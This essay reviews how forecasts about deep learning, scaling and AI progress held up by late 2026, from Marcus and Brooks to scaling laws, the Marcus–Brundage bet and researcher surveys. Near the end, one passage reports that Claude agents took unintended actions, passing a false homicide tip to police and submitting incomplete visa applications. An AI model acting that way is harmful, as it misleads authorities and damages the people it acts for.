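| Limit in 2018 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs a great deal of data | Still true of pretraining, but a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly to new problems | Mostly overcome |
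| Has no natural way to handle nested structure, such as clauses within clauses | Mostly overcome; models write long, deeply nested programs |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated | Mostly overcome |
| Is not transparent enough | Still holds |
| Does not combine well with existing knowledge | Partly holds; models absorb knowledge from text, but engineers can't easily correct a single fact |
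| Cannot by itself tell causes from correlations | Partly holds; models reason well about causes, but training still picks up misleading clues |
| Assumes a mostly stable world | Partly holds; the weights stay fixed after training, so developers let models search the web |
| Gives answers that often can't be fully trusted | Still holds, though people can now check some answers automatically, such as formal proofs |
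| Is hard to build dependable systems with | Partly holds; companies sell many such systems but can't guarantee how they will behave |

Marcus qualified nearly every item with the words "thus far", so most of the list describes deep learning as it stood in 2018 and isn't a forecast. He did make two forecasts. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", which was badly wrong, since the networks that changed the field came soon afterwards. He also predicted that reaching general intelligence would require other techniques as well, which is harder to judge. Today's systems combine a neural network with search engines, calculators and proof checkers, which Marcus can count in his favour, but most of their ability comes from the network, which learned language without hand-written rules.

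Marcus cited similar doubts from Hinton, who had told the news site Axios in September 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and thought researchers should throw it all away and start again. Developers still train every leading model with backpropagation. People who cite Hinton's record, for or against him, seldom mention this remark.

In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus objects that Yann LeCun had portrayed him as a late convert to deep learning. He is right, since his 2018 paper had said "I don't think we should abandon deep learning". In the same article he claims "lasting predictive value" for his criticism, which is fair for what he said about transparency and trust but not for his warning that deep learning might be approaching a wall.

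### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published several dozen predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. No other sceptic of deep learning has kept such a complete public record of how their predictions turned out. He used three kinds of date: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In each review he marked the dates that had passed as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. The table lists the predictions most relevant to deep learning and chatbots.

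| Prediction | Date | Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Academics begin to grumble about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Accurate; it was "already happening" when he wrote |
| The technical press reports those limits | By 2018 | Accurate |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Accurate |
| Investors realise they need more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic; it happened sooner |
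| A generally agreed "next big thing" emerges beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Accurate; large language models in 2023 |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic |

Brooks's grade for his prediction about the popular press is the easiest to dispute. In January 2020 he thought reporters had not quite said that the era of deep learning was over. A year later he marked the prediction as accurate, mainly because of an article in *The Economist* headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That article was about AI's limits rather than the end of the deep learning era, and within two years ChatGPT had made deep learning far more famous.

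The "next big thing" prediction is harder to judge. Large language models are a product of deep learning, so an outsider could say that they cannot be beyond it. Brooks gave a reasonable defence in 2018, when a reader named Yann, apparently LeCun, objected in the comments that the general idea was not going away. Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype would move on, and that students applying to graduate school would soon mention a new "poster child". In January 2022, in a passage that New Savanna (2022) reproduces, he again described the prediction as being about what would replace deep learning as the "go to hot topic". If the prediction was about fashion, he was right, but it is then no evidence that the technique had limits. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) repeats the "beyond deep learning" wording and counts the arrival of language models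 as a success.

Brooks may have graded his prediction about the conversational agent too harshly. In 2024 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT remember things between conversations, which a lenient judge might count as meeting the deadline.

Brooks's scores cover only the predictions in his tables, but he made other statements that were at least as testable. In January 2021 he wrote that he saw no real candidates for the next big thing. In the same post he called GPT-3 a "mirage" and wrote that its ramblings would keep it out of "any serious product". ChatGPT, released less than two years later, ran on an improved version of GPT-3. In January 2023 he predicted that language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. DARPA's panels had used the phrase "may find a niche" about neural networks in 1989.

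In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He admitted that in 2018 he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date he predicted. A week later, in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, Hiltzik (2026) told readers to be thankful for Brooks. Brooks deserves the praise for his record on machines in the physical world. He expected it to take at least ten years before robots could put a parcel inside a front door or help an elderly person out of bed, and they still can't do either.

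The format also helped Brooks. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it succeeds even if the event never happens. Brooks acknowledges this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), where he calls his forecasts for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. In that July post he also dropped the long tables and graded seven predictions early, leaving 19 open, five of them "not in my lifetime". He was careful about some of the early grades. For driverless taxis in 50 US cities, he relaxed his definition to include cars with remote human helpers, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong. The earliest year for the first driverless taxi service is 2022 in the 2018 post and 2021 in the 2026 post, probably because of a copying error.

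### A prediction without a date

Brooks's more recent claims about neural networks are vaguer. In January 2025 he wrote that language models had improved greatly as they grew from "smallish to largish", but that further growth would probably not make them better. They have improved a great deal since, though not only through growth. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published on 8 November 2026, Brooks makes a more modest argument, based on the history of steam power.

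Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may stop solving new problems, as steam power did by about 1900. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, and later improvements let them drive factories, trains and ocean-going ships. The steam turbine, introduced in 1884, still generates much of the world's electricity, but steam was no use for aircraft. Brooks does not know when neural networks and reinforcement learning might reach their limits, or how far they can go first. He wants researchers to start on successors now, because new technologies take decades to become practical.

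This is sensible research advice but hardly a forecast, because it gives no date or milestone and so will be compatible with whatever happens in the next ten years. The comparison doesn't support pessimism either, since people kept finding new uses for steam for almost two centuries.

### Who foresaw scaling?

The recollections of people who say they bet on scaling early are specific, but most became public only after the bet had succeeded.

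Andrew Ng, who started the Google Brain research team, recalls in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (Ng, 2024) that the idea of scaling up neural networks was controversial when he took it up. He writes that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, advised him in about 2008 to work on inventing algorithms instead. A graph by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, which Ng presented in 2010, convinced him to pursue scaling because it showed that several kinds of network all became more accurate as they grew. He then made scaling the main goal of Google Brain.

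Ng gives no record of Bengio's advice, so that part of his account depends on his memory of a conversation sixteen years earlier. The rest has better support. Coates, Lee and Ng published their results in 2011, and in 2012 Google Brain trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores. But the 2011 paper was about networks with a single layer of learned features, tested on small pictures. It supports Ng's claim that he believed bigger networks would work better, but it does not show that he expected anything like today's language models.

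Dario Amodei says that in 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI did not publish it, and the public knows of it mainly from Amodei's interviews. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the document argued clever new methods matter little compared with about seven things, including computing power, the quantity and quality of data, and a training goal that works at any scale. He said it was not specifically about language models. He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so either the year or that detail must be wrong.

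A memo that appears after the event is weak evidence of foresight, even if it is genuine. Suppose that in 2017 a hundred researchers each wrote a private memo naming the idea that would matter most, choosing at random among ten ideas. About ten would be right by luck. If those ten later talk about their memos and the other ninety keep quiet, the public hears only the correct predictions. Brooks's lists avoid this problem because he published all the predictions together, before he knew which would be right.

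What people did at the time is better evidence, because it took money or effort. Amodei helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which was an expensive bet on scaling. In May 2018, he and Danny Hernandez also published an analysis on OpenAI's website showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months. They argued that it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the time. They did not predict what such systems would do, but the analysis shows that Amodei was taking scaling seriously two years before GPT-3.

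Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had built a good deal into the successful networks, such as the convolutional design that lets an image network recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture.

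Results over the next few years supported Sutton on the example of convolutional design. In 2020 Google researchers trained image networks without it. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better after pretraining on 300 million. Brooks was still right that people choose the task and the data.

People often cite Sutton's essay as a forecast of the success of language models, but it does not mention them, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier. Sutton himself doubts that they are a good example of the essay's argument. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models build in human knowledge because they depend on text written by people, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

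## The dispute over scaling, 2020 to 2026

Sutton based his case for computing power on examples from the history of AI. Ten months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly at OpenAI, published a formula relating a language model's prediction error to its size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the error fell smoothly as the models grew. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. People have argued ever since about how far this trend continues and what the error measures.

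### What the scaling laws predict

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

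Kaplan and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, loss is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the weights cuts the loss by about 5%. They found similar rules for data and computing power.

| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | −0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | −0.095 | 20% |
| Computing power, spent in the best way | −0.050 | 11% |

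A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. With ten times as many weights, the loss would be 1.68 and the probability about 19%. Each rule holds only while no other factor limits performance. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening, even at the largest values they tested, but noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

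In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice on how to use computing power. Under the 2020 rules, a developer with ten times as much computing power should use 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow about equally, by a little over three times each. They trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about as much computing power. Their formula for a model's loss also has a constant term, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains as the loss of an ideal model. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below it.

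The 2020 forecast that larger models would have lower loss held up, but the recipe for building them did not. Neither formula gives the loss at which a model will be able to translate, do arithmetic or write a program. The formulas are also not derived from a theory, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists why loss follows a power law as an open question.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

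In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern used the curves to make a claim about intelligence. He described a "strong scaling hypothesis" that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge, they can simply train bigger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

Gwern's argument starts from the fact that some abilities reduce a model's loss only slightly. A model learns spelling and common words early because they help with nearly every token. Abilities learned later help with fewer tokens. A model that always matches "Janelle" with "she" has a lower loss than one that guesses between "she" and "he", but by less than 0.02 bits per character (loss is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2). Keeping track of who is dead in a story reduces loss by far less. Gwern concluded that the last small improvements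 require most of what people call understanding, so a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it.

He also admitted that this had never quite convinced him, because a model might need more text than exists, or might keep memorising facts without learning to reason. He had been sceptical of scaling since about 2004. Before GPT-3, he suspected that the curves would start to bend at around 100 billion weights, but they had not bent at GPT-3's 175 billion.

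Gwern's most exact forecast was about loss. He estimated GPT-3's loss at 1.73 and calculated that a future GPT-4 with up to a thousand times the computing power would reach about 1.24. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss on comparable text, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast. He also raised the question of what abilities the improvement would bring, answered "I don't know", and added that he knew of nobody who did.

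Some of his other expectations can be judged.

- He thought many language benchmarks, such as WinoGrande, a test of common sense, would "fall" by ten trillion weights. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, against about 94% for people.
- He asked whether researchers would soon be discussing a model that handled text, images and video, 100 times as large as GPT-3, at the centre of an agent trained on thousands of tasks such as coding. A note in the essay from October 2025 answers, "Roughly, yes."
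- He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. They did both after ChatGPT appeared.

Gwern reviewed the essay in May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and concluded that it held up. He also made new predictions there and has since added comments in brackets. The one he calls "the most important wrong prediction" was that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He had also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by images altered to mislead them, which he now marks as unproven. But he had suggested mathematics as a field where something intractable might suddenly become possible, and that looks very good in 2026. Gwern is judging his own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but he leaves the original wording next to the verdict, so readers can disagree.

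The 2020 essay contains a doubtful retelling too. Gwern wrote that nobody had foreseen the rise of deep learning except "a few diehard connectionists", and put Moravec first among his examples. Moravec foresaw what cheap computing would make possible, but he was hardly a diehard connectionist. In 1991 he called neural networks one of the fads of the 1980s.

### The octopus and the table

Some critics thought that no amount of text would teach a model what words mean. In July 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which contains a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the line and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other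 islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and doesn't know what the words refer to.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as a link between words and something outside language, so the conclusion follows almost from the definition, and no chatbot's performance could refute it. But their prediction that the octopus would fail is about behaviour, and they tested it by giving GPT-2 the question about the bear. They printed its useless answers in an appendix. Later that year Gwern gave GPT-3 the same question and got mostly sensible advice. Today's models also learn from images and from running code, which Bender and Koller could count as links to the world outside language,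 but GPT-3 had learned only from text. By the time *New York* magazine retold the story in a March 2023 profile of Bender, ChatGPT could also answer the islander's question.

Yann LeCun made a narrower claim in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text in the world explained this. Chatbots were answering questions about the example correctly by early 2023.

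LeCun seems to have assumed that a model can learn a fact only if somebody has written it down. People rarely write that a cup moves with the table under it, but they do write about trays, carts, trucks and spilled drinks, and a model that predicts such passages well has to learn what they have in common. LeCun's original example was one fact about one table, but his claim is usually retold more broadly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that LeCun had predicted that even GPT-5000 could not reason about physical interactions with the real world. LeCun's wider view is that machines need to learn from video and other sensory data before they can act competently in the world. Whether he is right about that is still unsettled, and the slow progress of household robots, which Brooks predicted, gives his view some support.

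### What Marcus meant by a wall

Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. The text is more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He described the scaling laws as observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law of chip progress arguably had. He also objected that predicting words is a poor measure of comprehension.

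He cited a DeepMind finding that scaling helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than with other abilities, and a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. When he and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 with a story about somebody who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. He also described a competition in the computer game NetHack where a program that worked with symbols outscored the best deep learning entry three to one.

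People have since used the word "wall" for at least four claims:

- Enlarging models by pretraining alone will not produce general intelligence.
- Further scaling will bring smaller and smaller returns.
- AI will stop improving.
- The AI business will disappoint its investors.

The first two claims are in the 2022 essay, and its title suggests the third. Marcus added the claim about business in August 2023.

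### Pretraining alone and general intelligence

This is Marcus's strongest point. Nobody has produced general intelligence by pretraining alone, and the leading companies no longer rely on it alone. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the *reasoning models*. These write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and their developers train them with rewards for reaching correct solutions. In his February 2025 article *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus argued that he had predicted the need for new techniques and that the wall essay had been vindicated.

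Marcus had specifically recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. He pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used a "rule-based reward system" to train R1, its reasoning model, which is a neural network that writes its steps in ordinary words and code. The rules check R1's answers during training, but the network does the reasoning. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that solves olympiad geometry problems, better supports his case, since its neural network suggests new lines and points while a symbolic program works out what follows from them.

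Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining more credit. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If that is right, Marcus was correct that pretraining needs additions but underestimated how much it would contribute. The disagreement is hard to settle because no company has a reason to build a leading model with pretraining alone.

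### Diminishing returns

Kaplan's formula already predicts diminishing returns. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the negative exponents as diminishing returns. Supporters of scaling accepted this from the beginning, so the claim that returns are diminishing adds something only if the gains shrink faster than the formula predicts, or if lower loss stops making models more useful.

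In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that larger models were bringing smaller improvements than their developers had hoped. The Information described a model that OpenAI called Orion internally and released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Sutskever, by then at his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

OpenAI published its own record two years later, giving the loss of its pretrained models on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. OpenAI calls this loss "log-perplexity". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures.

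| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | About 0.68 to 0.70 |

The evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

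The slow years support the reports of late 2024. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and a fall of that size takes more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. That suggests OpenAI's models improved very little on this measure between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. This was partly OpenAI's choice. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, because it was getting better returns from training models to reason.

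Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the same data as confirming that there was no plateau. That is true of 2026 but fits the previous three years less well. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in about six months as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People who said in late 2024 that pretraining had slowed were describing OpenAI's models fairly well, but those who expected the slowdown to last were wrong within about fifteen months.

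Scaling in the strict sense may not have caused the acceleration. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further cut in loss takes more computing power than the last. Better methods and better data also lower the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. The 2020 formula described what happens when developers enlarge a model and keep the method the same, but by 2026 they were changing the method too.

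Loss is still a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI expects something transformative at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and at METR's fitted rate a model could go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. But OpenAI's forecast, at least in this form, doesn't name any ability whose absence would prove it wrong, and Gwern was more candid in 2020 in saying "I don't know."

### Whether progress stopped

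GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's essay and was much better than GPT-3 at reasoning and common sense, where scaling had seemed to falter. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely counts two more announcements that deep learning had hit a wall, citing the reports of November 2024 and the response to GPT-5 in August 2025, when *New Scientist* described the model's gains as modest and the *Financial Times* asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?"

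OpenAI had encouraged high expectations for GPT-5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the release. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the backlash was "validating" what Marcus had been saying for years. But many of the disappointed users were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It put GPT-4 at about five minutes, o3 at about an hour and a half and GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours, so GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was far larger than its gain over o3.

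In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported the release that month in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts". A sign error had invalidated the three. The release contradicts the prediction that "AI will stop improving".

Lovely explains the repeated false alarms with overlapping S-curves. A new idea brings slow gains, then fast ones, then slow ones again, and by then researchers have moved on to the next idea. The final slowdown looks like a wall to anyone watching only one idea. Reasoning models arrived at about the time the gains from pretraining slowed. Lovely compares this to chipmaking, where engineers kept finding new methods as old ones reached their limits, and grants that the pattern can't go on forever.

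Lovely wrote the article about a year before publishing it, so it does not draw on the 2026 results. Lovely credits Marcus with coining the "wall" in 2022, but Marcus had already written in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching one. Lovely also writes that the curve has stayed "steady and steep" on basically any measure of capabilities. OpenAI's loss was neither until 2026, although loss isn't a capability in the ordinary sense.

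### Whether business disappointed

Marcus made the business claim in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, published in August 2023. He reported rumours that companies were earning hundreds of millions of dollars from generative AI, while investors valued them as if the market would be worth trillions. He wrote that the revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come", but acknowledged that it could grow a thousandfold.

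Revenue has grown several hundredfold. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning $100 billion a year between them by July 2026, so the part of the claim about revenue has failed. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) describes an even broader version of the claim, that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. AI's results in mathematics alone are hard to reconcile with that.

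Marcus's other economic arguments have held up better. In 2023 he predicted that companies using similar methods and data would be unable to keep a technical lead, and that competition would lower prices and make profits scarce. Prices have since fallen a great deal, and several companies now compete closely. Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026) that the leading AI companies had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic. There is also some evidence that demand has been weaker than investors hoped. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below an earlier projection.

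AI shares were falling sharply when Marcus wrote. He noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and that those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he wrote that it looked as though the bubble had "finally popped". He reasoned partly that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which had been financing much of the industry, and that a successor would be less willing to make such bets. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later, on 23 November, NPR reported.

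Falling share prices can show that investors paid too much, but they are weak evidence of whether the technology works. Railway shares crashed in the nineteenth century even though the trains worked. Marcus may turn out to be right about the bubble, but that would not make him right about the other three claims.

### How Marcus grades himself

Marcus has returned to the 2022 essay several times. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), he reviewed 21 of its points and marked none of them wrong. He called the essay "right on the money" and said he would only have softened the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all.

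Many of the 21 claims were safe, such as that AI is full of hype and that no radiologist had lost a job to a machine. The list leaves out the claim that events could most easily have refuted, that deep learning was perhaps already near a point of diminishing returns. At least one of Marcus's verdicts was mistaken when he gave it. He wrote that driverless cars still had "no commercial rollout", but Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

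Marcus conceded a little more in the February 2025 article. He wrote that the essay had not anticipated how well OpenAI's research assistant, Deep Research, might work, and that he had published it "too soon". He also wrote that there had been only one more giant leap since the essay, GPT-4, and called this broadly consistent with his warnings, though he acknowledged that the essay had made no such prediction. This argument has become the weakest part of the article in the two years since.

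By November 2026 he was writing about money. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but did not revisit his claim about diminishing returns. The month's biggest news about pretraining came nine days later. A short biography under another of his articles, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, states that nearly all his predictions about the limits of neural networks since 2001 "have held true". His 2018 and 2022 remarks about a wall are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless they concern only pretraining on its own.

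Marcus and Lovely mostly agree about what happened. Both say that scaling up pretraining brought smaller gains in 2024 and that developers then found another method. Marcus counts this change as a success for his essay, because he had written that scaling would not be enough, while Lovely counts it as a failure, because progress continued. Who is right depends on how a reader in March 2022 would have understood the essay. Someone who read only the title would have been badly misled. A reader of the whole text would have correctly expected that AI needed new ideas, but would also have expected those ideas to come from symbolic AI, and probably expected a long delay first.

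He was right about unreliability, which has mattered most to people who use these systems. Language models still invent facts, and giving them tools has led to new kinds of errors. AI Forecast Ledger summarises an October 2026 report by Anthropic on unintended actions by its Claude models, which included passing a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and submitting incomplete visa applications on a government website. It also links to a study that found programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. Models make far fewer errors than GPT-3 did, so his claim is weaker than it was in 2022, but it still holds.

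### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has made at least one prediction that leaves less room for argument. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks are these:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
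2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
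8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must do all but one of the last four tasks with little or no human help. For the proofs, the two later suggested testing the AI on 20 papers from different areas, all of which it must convert correctly. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges will decide, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it.

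Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. Those odds are fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance (10/11) of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

Brundage's odds look much better in December 2026. He can miss two tasks and still win, so he needs at least two of the last four even if AI manages all of the first six. The two most likely are discoveries and proofs. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the October manuscripts include the kind of work that would have made a human mathematician famous. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model produced most of it from a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's November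 post "...and the proof is checked in Lean".

If the judges accept those two and reject the books and screenplays, Brundage must win all of the first six. Three of those six require work without invented facts, invented cases or bugs. The bet may therefore depend on reliability, the weakness Marcus has the best record of predicting. The judges will rule after the end of 2027 and may take months.

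## Forecasts collected and scored in bulk, 2012 to 2026

Famous forecasters are a biased sample. Marcus, Brooks and Kurzweil are well known partly because they made bold claims, while many people who made less quotable forecasts have been forgotten. Since 2012, several groups have collected forecasts in large numbers, or asked for them before the outcomes were known, and kept the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

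### The first collection of dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 published statements about AI, which Yudkowsky's institute had gathered. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely and did not converge over the decades. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Armstrong and Sotala also saw no difference between experts' dates and everyone else's, which suggested that experts had no special knowledge of the timing.

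The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, pointed out in 2016 that the data set had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how the forecaster arrived at the date, in which one option was "expert authority". That label could apply to a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion, but not to an expert who had built a model. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

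AI Impacts then compared the forecasters by occupation and found that people who worked specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, but people who think general AI is a century away are unlikely to spend a career on it. People are probably also more willing to publish a forecast about something they expect soon. A collection of published forecasts will therefore lean towards early dates even if it includes all the ones that proved wrong.

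The lack of convergence did not depend on the faulty column, so that finding stands.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because they include people who have not chosen to make a public prediction. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them replied. The respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks.

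In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers with what had happened. The researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

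Grace asked researchers the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts were much worse. Nine tasks had been achieved sooner than the new median forecasts and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and managed five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away. They also predicted future dates for some things that had already happened. A program had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for that was 2027.

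Alexander suspected that many researchers had no worked-out model and named a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. If everyone always says "six years" and the event comes in 2023, the people asked in 2016 look prescient and those asked in 2022 look foolish. The median forecast moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and always naming the same number of years. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 researchers expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every *occupation* by 2138.

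Alexander's verdict on the two surveys needs revising now that AI has done some of the hardest tasks on the list.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Year AI managed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
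| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

How accurate a survey looks can depend on the year someone grades it. On the two mathematical tasks, the researchers who looked accurate in 2023 gave forecasts that were 26 and 40 years too late. The researchers who looked inaccurate had revised both dates sharply, so their forecasts were only 2 and 11 years too late.

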